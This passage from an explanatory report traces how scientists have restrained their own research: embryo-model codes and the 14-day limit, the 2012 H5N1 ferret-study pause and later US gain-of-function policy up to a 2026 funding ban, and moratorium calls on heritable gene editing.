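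Researchers who follow the code submit their projects to specialist oversight and may not place an embryo model in the uterus of a woman or an animal. The drafters acknowledged that the code has no legal force and hoped that funders and journals would reject work that did not meet it. They could not copy the 14-day limit, because the models skip the first days of development and do not develop on an embryo's timetable. Kathy Niakan, a Cambridge biologist who helped write the code, said it would let scientists "proceed confidently, while maintaining public trust", according to the University of Exeter's *Pioneering new Code of Practice on stem cell-based embryo models in research*. Her remark suggests that she wanted to protect the field, but it is weaker evidence of a wish to forestall regulation than Box's memo, since she did not mention regulation.

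In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics supported the code but doubted that voluntary rules alone would prevent a public backlash and hasty intervention by governments or courts. It warned that treating the models as embryos in law had effectively stopped such research in Australia. The council therefore wants Parliament to amend the Act to distinguish models from embryos, ban implanting the models, and let regulators test flexible forms of oversight. As in the 1980s, a moderate statute is attractive partly because it could prevent a harsher one. Ministers had shown little urgency, and in July 2025 the government said it had made no formal assessment of how to regulate the models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

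The 14-day limit has begun to restrict research because scientists can now keep embryos alive long enough to reach it. The HFEA recommended an extension in 2024. On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council proposed a legal maximum of 30 days. The HFEA would approve and enforce a specific limit for each project that goes beyond 14 days. The council said this would let researchers study how the neural tube closes and organs begin to form. Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, called the proposal "macabre and deeply inhumane", according to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026).

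Any extension would need a change in the law. Parliament last amended the Act in 2008, and in June 2026 PoliticsHome noted that the government had still not formally responded to separate reforms that the HFEA proposed in 2023.

Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, questioned whether the 14-day limit had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she suggested that it may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept", since scientists called for an extension once they could use one. Her account fits the limit's history, since it did not restrict researchers in 1984. But they have obeyed it since it began to restrict them, and today they destroy embryos at 14 days that they could keep alive for longer. The limit had become a criminal law before it began to restrict them, so their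 compliance is little evidence of whether a voluntary limit would have held.

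## The bird flu research pause of 2012 and the rules that followed

In January 2012, influenza researchers stopped a group of experiments that their governments still allowed. They announced a 60-day pause, but it lasted a year. During the pause, the United States issued its first general policy on research that could be misused. It has rewritten its rules several times since, and in July 2026 it barred federal funding for such experiments.

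### The ferret experiments

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had infected few people but killed more than half of them. It did not spread from person to person, but health officials feared that it might evolve to do so. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, traces the American rules to two laboratories that altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one study at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The results suggested that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but did not establish that the altered viruses would spread among people or remain as deadly if they did.

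Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The press seized on the story, and biosecurity specialists objected to the experiment and to his plan to publish it in full.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises it on legitimate research that others could misuse, to review both manuscripts. The board had no power over publication, but it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the main conclusions and leave out details that could help someone repeat the work to do harm. Its chair said the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefits, although the board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate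 need for them. The government passed the request to the journals on 20 December. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reported that the journals and the authors agreed, on condition that somebody create a way to share the details with other flu researchers.

The board reversed itself in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of one and 12 to 6 for full publication of the other. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

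Withholding details of the experiments might hinder a terrorist, but it could not prevent the virus from escaping from a laboratory, which worried some researchers more than terrorism did. Many argued that such work belonged only in laboratories with the highest safety rating, biosafety level 4. Fouchier and Kawaoka had worked one level below that. Only a halt to the experiments would remove the risk of an escape during the debate.

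### The letter of 20 January 2012

The 39 signers came from eight countries and included staff of the NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to MDedge's *H5N1 Flu Moratorium*. They paused research that could make H5N1 more transmissible and agreed not to experiment with live viruses already able to spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. The signers promised nothing about publication, so journals could still publish the two disputed papers.

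The signers also did not concede that the experiments were too dangerous. They wrote of a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and assured the public that trained staff had done the work in secure laboratories. They said that scientists needed to "clearly explain the benefits of this important research", and proposed an international forum to do so. Kawaoka told *Nature* that he hoped for ways to "enable the research to go forward while minimizing risks". Fouchier compared the pause to the one before Asilomar, when Paul Berg's group did not know how great the hazards were. The flu researchers, however, wanted time to persuade other people that the hazards were under control.

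Accounts of who started the pause differ slightly. Fouchier named himself, Kawaoka and Adolfo García-Sastre, a flu researcher at Mount Sinai Medical Center in New York. *Science*'s news service reported that Paul Keim, the chair of the advisory board, had promoted the idea along with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP News. Keim had no authority to order a halt, but if the report is right, an official adviser was encouraging the researchers to stop work that his board had just found too risky to publish in full.

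On the day the pause began, NIH director Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had paid for both studies, praised the signers for their responsibility. They said that the NIH, the CDC and other US agencies that did or funded such research would also abide by the pause. It was therefore not really voluntary for researchers who relied on those agencies. Fauci told the Financial Times that it was right to get off the "unnecessary fast track" of a debate conducted in sound bites (KFF Health News, *Scientists Halt Bird Flu Research For 60 Days Amid Safety Concerns*, 2012). He conceded that 60 days was short, but said that researchers had been worried about an open-ended moratorium.

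### Why they paused

Fouchier acknowledged in an interview that the initiators feared a government halt. A garbled repost of the interview, *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier* (2021), is unreliable for his exact words but shows that he was more guarded than the news summary suggests. Asked whether governments might have acted if the researchers had not paused, he said he could not rule it out. He had no clear sign that a ban was coming, only the impression that prominent critics could influence the White House. He also said that funding agencies and governments had advised a pause, so the initiators were partly anticipating official action and partly following official advice.

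He also worried that strict new guidelines for screening research proposals could hinder the life sciences for years, which he considered more serious than the damage a pause would do to young scientists' careers.

The threat was more concrete than the one biologists had faced in 1974, since the US government had already intervened over the two papers. Congress soon took an interest too. In April 2012, a biosecurity specialist who was one of the work's main critics told a Senate committee that he opposed publishing even Fouchier's revised manuscript, because the virus might kill an extraordinarily high share of the people it infected and be very hard to stop (Inglesby 2012). The testimony came too late to influence the January letter, but it suggests that Fouchier's concern was realistic.

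The pause interrupted work at only a few laboratories. Fouchier's group was close to confirming which mutations mattered and had to stop. A junior colleague who had spent four years on the project had to put his breakthrough on hold. According to the same interview, about ten scientists who did similar work discussed the pause first, then recruited some 30 others who were not doing such experiments but might have. Most signers therefore gave up only the option of starting such work.

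There is good evidence that the initiators of the pause wanted to forestall outside regulation, but little evidence that the other signers did. Fear of harm was prominent among Berg and his colleagues but is hard to find here. The signers may have had private doubts that they left out of a public letter, but Fouchier and Kawaoka defended the experiments in everything they said at the time.

### From 60 days to a year

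The pause outlasted its original deadline. The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the two studies on 16 and 17 February 2012 and recommended that the pause continue until the relevant authorities had fully clarified the safety and security conditions for further work. The researchers agreed, accepting the open-ended halt they had hoped to avoid. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, had predicted in January that nobody could agree on an international plan in 60 days.

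In October, the three scientists who had initiated the pause, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), argued in a commentary, *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, that the research was essential to prepare for a pandemic and that some countries had now met the WHO's conditions. They wanted to learn how readily the virus could adapt to mammals and whether adaptation would make it less deadly. They wrote that scientists in countries that had not yet decided on safety conditions should continue to wait, but that it was unreasonable to hold back everyone until every country had decided.

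National authorities had reached different conclusions by then:

- In the Netherlands, the government's advisers on genetic modification found that the conditions in Erasmus's original permit were still appropriate.
- Canada's public health agency had put H5N1 viruses capable of spreading efficiently between people in the highest risk group, which required the highest level of containment.
- In the United States, a committee had reviewed laboratory conditions for the altered viruses but had not yet published its advice.

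After nearly nine months, the laboratory at the centre of the dispute could resume work under the same containment as before, although Canada would have required stricter containment for similar viruses. The Dutch advisers may have been right that the original precautions were adequate, but the pause had produced no common standard, even though an escaped flu virus would spread beyond the country that had approved the experiment.

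Fouchier and colleagues also argued that questions about oversight, ethics and misuse applied to all infectious disease research, so they were no reason to delay work on H5N1 in particular. They had a point about misuse, since a terrorist could exploit other research too. But few experiments on infectious disease could start a pandemic if they went wrong.

On 23 January 2013, the original 39 signers and one more declared the pause over. Their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues), stated that the pause's aims had "been met in some countries" and were close to being met in others. Governments had decided what precautions to require, but the researchers themselves decided that this was enough to end the pause, and no outside body had to agree.

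The researchers mainly argued, as quoted in Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*, that a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. The natural threat makes the knowledge more valuable, but a laboratory escape remains just as likely. Butler (2012), in *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*, had already reported fears that the danger would multiply as more laboratories took up the work.

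Scientists in the Netherlands, Canada and China could now resume their experiments, but Kawaoka and others with American funding had to wait for the US government to decide whether to allow or fund the work.

### The first American rules

When the controversy began, the United States had no general policy on experiments that create or strengthen pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. People soon called such work gain-of-function research. The term is imprecise because it can refer to any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes are harmless. The main federal measures since then are listed below.

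| Date | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Work with 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins that might have one of seven effects, such as easier spread | The funding agency weighs risks and benefits and reviews a safety plan |
| February 2013 | Work likely to let H5N1 viruses spread through the air among mammals | The health department reviews proposals against seven criteria |
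| October 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Federal funding stops, except for urgent needs |
| December 2017 | Work that would create or use enhanced pathogens likely to cause a severe pandemic | The health department reviews proposals against eight criteria |
| May 2024 | A broader range of pandemic pathogens, together with other research open to misuse | Higher-level review of the most dangerous work, due to start in May 2025 |
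| July 2026 | Work with any harmful biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal funding |

The March 2012 policy revived a recommendation that the advisory board had made in 2007. It would have caught the H5N1 experiments when they were proposed, but Epstein criticises it for holding research that might start a pandemic to the same standard as work with much smaller risks.

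The 2013 framework was a direct response to the H5N1 dispute. The NIH had presented a draft to flu researchers from around the world at a workshop in December 2012, and the researchers later cited the workshop as a reason to end the pause. The final version came out on 21 February 2013, four weeks after the pause ended. When an agency wanted to fund an experiment, officials above that agency would review it, which reduced the conflict of interest. They would approve the experiment only if it met every criterion, including that no safer method could answer the same question.

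Epstein considers one criterion the most important and calls it the "No Blue Sky" principle. Under it, researchers could create a virus only if it could also evolve naturally. Otherwise the experiment would add a new danger to study a disease that would probably never occur outside the laboratory.

### Accidents and the split of 2014

In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported a series of safety failures. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated samples and had contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with H5N1. They also found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. None of these incidents involved viruses that scientists had made more dangerous, but they showed that even well-equipped laboratories make mistakes.

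Scientists disagreed over what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. It also wanted a comparison with safer experiments. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential". It added that risks and benefits are hard to assess accurately because the results of research are often unexpected.

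Scientists for Science reasonably argued that nobody can reliably quantify what an experiment will teach, and that estimates of rare accidents rest on little data. But this uncertainty also makes it hard to show that the benefits are large enough. Discussing a later policy, Epstein argues that ordinary basic research needs no precise forecast of benefits, because a failed experiment usually wastes only money and effort, but that when research could cause a pandemic, researchers should be able to name specific benefits that justify the risk.

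The accidents also weakened the claim that existing precautions were enough, since the laboratories involved should have had some of the best procedures anywhere. But judging whether a particular experiment was worth doing still required finding out whether safer methods could yield similar knowledge, so the Cambridge group was right to ask for a comparison.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that it would stop funding the most worrying experiments until it had a new policy. It commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. A month later the advisory board recommended that officials review dangerous projects one by one. The Cambridge group got the halt and the formal assessment it wanted, and Scientists for Science could be satisfied that the government had not banned the work.

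The dispute came less than two years after Fouchier and Kawaoka had ended their own pause. They now opposed a halt that would last until assessors had measured the risks. This is consistent with the view that they had paused in 2012 because of public pressure, not because they doubted that the experiments were safe.

### Review by the health department, 2017–2024

The government's pause lasted more than three years for research funded by the health department, until the department adopted its review framework in December 2017. The framework applied to any pathogen that an experiment would make likely to spread widely and cause serious disease, even if the original organism was mild. It exempted work on vaccines and disease surveillance.

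Only four proposals went through the review in the next seven years. Officials approved two that the 2014 pause had frozen, after changes to lower the risk and increase the benefits. They funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. The reviews had some effect on the projects that reached them, but few did. In a survey of biosafety professionals cited by Epstein, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution. If most were right, the framework missed nearly all of the research it was meant to cover.

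The COVID-19 pandemic turned a specialist dispute into a national one. NIH money had supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where the outbreak began. The NIH had decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework covered the project, and it maintained that the viruses studied were too different from the pandemic virus to have produced it. The evidence on the pandemic's origin was still inconclusive when Epstein wrote in 2025. In July 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Fauci argued loudly at a hearing about whether the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul used the term for any experiment that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it only for work that required the department's review.

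In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring the White House science office to set or update a policy on federally funded research of this kind. The resulting policy, issued in May 2024, removed the exemptions for vaccines and surveillance. It also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, a change Epstein found hard to explain. Without that principle, a researcher could try to justify creating an implausible pathogen by saying that the basic knowledge might prove useful one day.

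### The funding ban of 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. That month President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a notice quoted by the University of Maine, the NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. Under the order, a new policy was also due within a few months. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one, and that the NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology.

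The administration published the policy on 28 July 2026. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy (United States Government, 2026) lists seven prohibited outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, or reviving an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund a project that seeks or seriously risks such an outcome and could do substantial harm to society. A project that might meet this definition goes to a single independent board, which checks that it does not. Researchers must attest in writing that they have assessed their own proposals, and those who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

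H5N1 experiments like those of 2011 would almost certainly fall under the ban, because their purpose was to learn whether the virus could spread among mammals. It is less clear how far the ban extends beyond them. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worried about its vague wording. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could turn out either too lenient or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease.

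Some of the projects already on hold support their concern. About half of the 40 that the government suspended in 2025 involve tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories could hinder the response to future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's strategy chief said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

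The suspended projects remain paused until the NIH sets its own requirements and the review board exists, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Funding agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The NIH is also preparing to replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate. A draft published in August, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

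### Did the pause affect the rules?

If the flu researchers hoped to prevent new rules, they failed within months, because the March 2012 policy appeared while their pause was in force. Its contents came from a proposal made five years before the letter, and nothing suggests that the pause hastened or delayed the policy.

The pause probably influenced the 2013 framework. It gave the NIH time to write rules while nobody was doing the experiments, and it gave researchers a chance to comment on the draft. The requirement that a virus be able to arise in nature also fits the researchers' argument for the work, which was that H5N1 might become transmissible naturally. Later reviews followed the framework's basic design, so any influence the researchers had on it lasted for years. But the NIH funded the work and could have suspended it even if the researchers hadn't volunteered to stop, and the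 public controversy gave it ample reason to write rules.

The pause may have helped keep Congress from passing a law by calming legislators, but the long wait for one is weak evidence that it did. Congress first mentioned enhanced pandemic pathogens in a statute in December 2022, almost eleven years after the letter. However, there is no good evidence that a bill was close to passing in 2012. The government could also control most of the research through grants, as it had with recombinant DNA, which made legislation less pressing.

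The 2012 pause had little influence on the later restrictions. The 2014 funding halt followed accidents in government laboratories, and COVID-19 drove much of the political pressure after 2020. Researchers' good conduct in 2012 could not reassure people about the accidents or the pandemic.

The voluntary pause covered signers in eight countries regardless of who funded them, whereas each American policy has depended on federal funding. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal funding to report dangerous experiments paid for by others, but it can only encourage wholly private laboratories to adopt similar checks. The United States Government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations would require a new law.

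## Calls to hold back from editing the human germline, 2015–2026

Unlike the flu researchers, who had paused their own experiments, a group of scientists who edited patients' body cells asked other scientists in March 2015 not to edit human embryos, partly because a scandal over embryos might damage their own field. A second group made a narrower request the same month. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, disregarded both requests in 2018 and went to prison. Several companies now hope to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and laws have hindered them more clearly than scientific opinion has.

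### Body cells and inherited changes

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The simplest tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a piece of RNA to find a matching stretch of DNA and an enzyme to cut it. The cell then repairs the cut, and researchers try to steer the repair so that it disables or corrects a gene.

Most medical gene editing concerns somatic cells, meaning cells other than eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. A bad edit can harm or kill the patient, but the patient's children are unlikely to inherit it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that US regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Germline editing changes embryos, eggs or sperm, so a child born afterwards could pass the change on to later generations.

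Edited embryos are also hard to check. CRISPR may alter some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which is called mosaicism. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing before a pregnancy, so they may not see errors in the rest. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can rely on embryo testing instead of editing. The strongest case for editing concerns couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that such couples account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States.

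### Two statements in March 2015

Early in 2015, scientists heard rumours that somebody had edited human embryos in a laboratory. Edward Lanphier was president of Sangamo BioSciences, a Californian company testing edited immune cells as a treatment for HIV, and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade and advocacy group. Lanphier, Urnov and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that scientists "should agree not to modify the DNA of human reproductive cells" (*Don't edit the human germ line*, 2015). They meant laboratory research as well as pregnancies. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Should human germline gene editing even be considered for future use?* (2015) notes that the request covered even the nonviable fertilised eggs that Chinese researchers had edited.

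Lanphier's group argued that the effects of germline editing on future generations were unpredictable, that others could exploit the research for enhancement, and that embryo screening was a better option for parents. They also acknowledged their own interest, since they all worked on somatic editing and worried that "a public outcry about such an ethical breach" could hinder it. They thought a voluntary moratorium might help the public distinguish somatic from germline editing.

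Lanphier and colleagues feared that an outcry could damage somatic therapy, which is direct evidence of a motive close to forestalling regulation. The damage could have come from new laws, nervous investors or nervous patients, and they did not say which they feared. They cited the bans on germline editing in 15 of 22 western European countries as a sign of consensus, so they were not trying to prevent legal limits on it. They also gave up little by making their request, because they worked on somatic cells. Paul Berg, by contrast, had postponed an experiment of his own in 1971.

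The second group included Berg and David Baltimore, both Asilomar organisers, and Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing. Most of its 18 members had met in Napa, California, that January. A week after the *Nature* article, Baltimore, Berg and colleagues (2015) published *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* in *Science*. They asked readers to "strongly discourage" any germline modification "for clinical application in humans", even in countries that might permit it, while scientists and governments discussed the matter. But they encouraged laboratory research on how accurately CRISPR worked in human and other cells. A scientist who edited an embryo and then destroyed it would therefore have gone against Lanphier's request but not Baltimore's.

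Several of these authors also had commercial interests, which they disclosed. Doudna and George Church of Harvard, for instance, had co-founded Editas Medicine to develop human therapies. The group did not mention a backlash, though they called public trust the most important lesson of the recombinant DNA era. They pointed out that countries with advanced bioscience already prohibited or tightly regulated germline modification in humans, so they were probably not trying to prevent such laws. They may have wanted to protect laboratory research, but their text does not establish that.

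Robert Pollack, whose objection had prompted Berg's postponement in 1971, thought the *Science* group had asked for too little. His *Eugenics Lurk in the Shadow of CRISPR* (2015) contrasted the size of the problem with "the modesty of their response to it". The philosophers Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu, who thought Lanphier's group had asked for too much, replied in *Germ-line editing* that many technologies, including IVF, had unpredictable effects on future generations when they were new.

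### The summit and He Jiankui

In December 2015 an international summit on gene editing adopted something close to the *Science* group's position. Its organising committee, which included Baltimore, Berg and Doudna, stated that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, the committee also wanted basic research on germline cells to go ahead under legal and ethical oversight. Lanphier's broader request, made nine months earlier, had not persuaded the field's leaders.

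In November 2018, at the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing in Hong Kong, He Jiankui described how he had edited human embryos and said that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a receptor that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls had no disease that the edit could cure. Researchers had linked the loss of CCR5 to a higher risk of severe complications from influenza and West Nile virus.

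He Jiankui met neither of the 2015 conditions. His colleagues' silence is further evidence that the norm was weak. Cohen (2019), in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists*, reported that at least half a dozen scientists knew that He planned to implant edited embryos or had already done so, and kept it confidential at his request. *Nature* later suggested creating a way for scientists to raise the alarm about dangerous research.

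A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, not of breaking with the scientific consensus. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. Foong (2025) records in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that China also changed its law and that He, now free, has continued gene-editing research without government support.

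The summit's organisers condemned He Jiankui's work but also called for "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical use, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* notes. Critics took this as a sign that some scientists were already preparing to go ahead.

### The 2019 call for a moratorium by nations

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children. They included Berg, Eric Lander of the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, and the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier. They addressed governments more than researchers. Each nation would promise not to approve any such use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. It could then approve a particular use if it:

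- gave public notice and consulted other countries;
- found in a transparent evaluation that the use was justified;
- established that there was broad agreement among its own people.

Laboratory research and somatic therapy could continue throughout. One signer, Wei Wensheng of Peking University, told Cohen that he especially wanted to keep the controversy from overshadowing somatic treatments, which was also Lanphier's worry. Lander acknowledged that nobody could send a country to jail for breaking its promise, but said, "You can enforce by international opprobrium."

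Baltimore agreed that germline editing was neither safe nor medically justified yet, but he opposed a moratorium and had called such a ban "draconian". This put him on the opposite side from Berg. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, argued that national laws already amounted to a ban and that a formal moratorium could cost researchers funding. Jin-Soo Kim of Seoul National University thought that investigating and punishing He Jiankui would do more to deter others. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, called the proposal too weak and wanted a legally binding international prohibition, though it accepted a moratorium as the minimum.

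O'Neill was largely right about the existing laws, but only about 30 countries had legislation that directly or indirectly barred clinical use. The proposal might have had the most effect in the other countries, by committing their governments to refuse approval. It would have had less effect on someone like He, who acted in secret.

Governments did not agree on such a framework. The World Health Organization published governance recommendations in 2021 and planned to review their implementation after three years. According to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework*, no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

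### Who frames the question

In *CRISPR Democracy*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) raised a more basic objection. They argued that scientists were once again defining the problem themselves, with Asilomar as their model. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 had set aside the deliberate release of modified organisms, and farmers, consumers and governments later fought bitterly over genetically modified crops. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha expected the summit to repeat the mistake by letting experts choose the questions and then inviting the public to discuss only those. They wanted societies to be free to reject a technology altogether.

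They also claimed that, for many American biomedical scientists, showing that self-regulation worked "was a tactic for avoiding premature legislative intervention". They supported this with the history of recombinant DNA and embryonic stem cell research, in which scientists accepted new oversight committees that Congress had not required. They offered no comparable evidence about the germline statements of 2015.

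The charge of narrowness fits the scientists of 1975 better than those of 2015. The summit organisers in effect answered it in their statement, *On Human Gene Editing*, in which Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues proposed a continuing international forum that would include patients, people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public. Their demand for societal consensus also went beyond technical risk. Baltimore and colleagues had already written that another venue was needed in countries whose regulators considered only safety and efficacy.

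The complaint about scientists' control is harder to answer. Scientific academies convened the summits, scientists dominated the committee that wrote the conditions, and nobody specified how to tell when a society had reached consensus. Opinion polls could not easily settle whether it had. In a 2020 Pew survey described by Undark, majorities in all 20 countries favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also considered research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

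In May 2025 the critics' network, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, held a summit that Hurlbut helped organise and Jasanoff opened. The summit ended with a call for an international charter on emerging technologies and human dignity, according to Spiked Media's *Global Observatory for Genome Editing 2025* (2025).

### The ten-year moratorium and the companies

Four days later, three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. One was the alliance Lanphier had chaired, which by then had more than 400 members in 25 countries, including companies, universities and patient groups. The others were the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), with over 4,000 specialists, and the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, a professional body for scientists and physicians.

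The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argued that researchers could not make heritable editing safe within ten years, that there was no compelling medical need for it, and that the world lacked both ethical consensus and adequate regulation. It also warned that moving too early could damage the credibility of genomic medicine as a whole. That November, after reports about new companies, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the warning that such ventures could undermine trust in "life-saving somatic gene therapies".

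The fear of a backlash had thus lasted for a decade, but these organisations asked governments to strengthen legal bans on germline editing rather than trying to forestall regulation. They also wanted to deny funding, patents and equipment to people who went ahead. The British embryologists of the 1980s had also wanted a law, but these organisations wanted one that would restrict other people's work.

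Fear of losing sales to a cheaper competitor is a weak explanation for these calls for now, because very few couples would need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease. A sceptic might still suspect that motive because of the difference in price. Lucas Harrington, who later co-founded the embryo-editing company Preventive, estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies routinely cost millions per patient.

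The entrepreneur Cathy Tie was the first to announce a company for making gene-edited babies, NPR (2025) reported. She said she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency". That company, later called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026), published in September, describes Origin's attempt to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. Preventive says it is investigating whether editing can be safe for severe genetic conditions. Bootstrap Bio has advertised the more contentious aim of giving more people access to "smart genes".

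### The norm and the law

Professional disapproval is not known to have stopped anyone determined to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It did not stop He, and most scientists and companies that have held back since then have also faced legal barriers. In the United States, Congress has added a provision to spending bills every year for about a decade that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos, which in effect makes such pregnancies illegal. Hurlbut, who has criticized how scientists govern themselves, told Undark that this provision had "held a line".

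The companies' plans suggest that they take such laws seriously. Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise the provision. Tie has since pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal limits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, and a founder of Bootstrap Bio has discussed testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. All three companies began preparing without waiting for the societal consensus that the 2015 summit required.

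Laboratory work shows even less sign of restraint. In 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported editing human embryos not meant for pregnancy using base editing, which changes DNA without cutting both strands. The method corrected some mutations and created others, according to a Chemical & Engineering News headline listed by ISCT. Knoepfler (2026) responded in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* with another call for a temporary moratorium, but only on heritable use.

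The norm has some influence of its own. In a 2026 column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist said that scientists had privately favoured a more relaxed approach to embryo editing, but that most were too timid to say so publicly. They may have feared their colleagues' disapproval, though the journalist also mentioned He's imprisonment. The Broad Institute has made its position enforceable by banning human germline modification in its CRISPR licences. Companies need a licence, but non-profit institutions can use the technology for internal research without one.

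Professional opinion can also change official rules. In 2025 South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its year-old guidelines after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected. A national consultation began in October 2026, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

Patients and companies can avoid national laws by going abroad. STAT found in 2026 that clinics in countries without regulation routinely offered three-person IVF, another technique that the United States prohibits. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have therefore asked for enforceable international rules on embryo editing, not just a voluntary pause.

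## AI ethics principles and research pledges, 2016–2025

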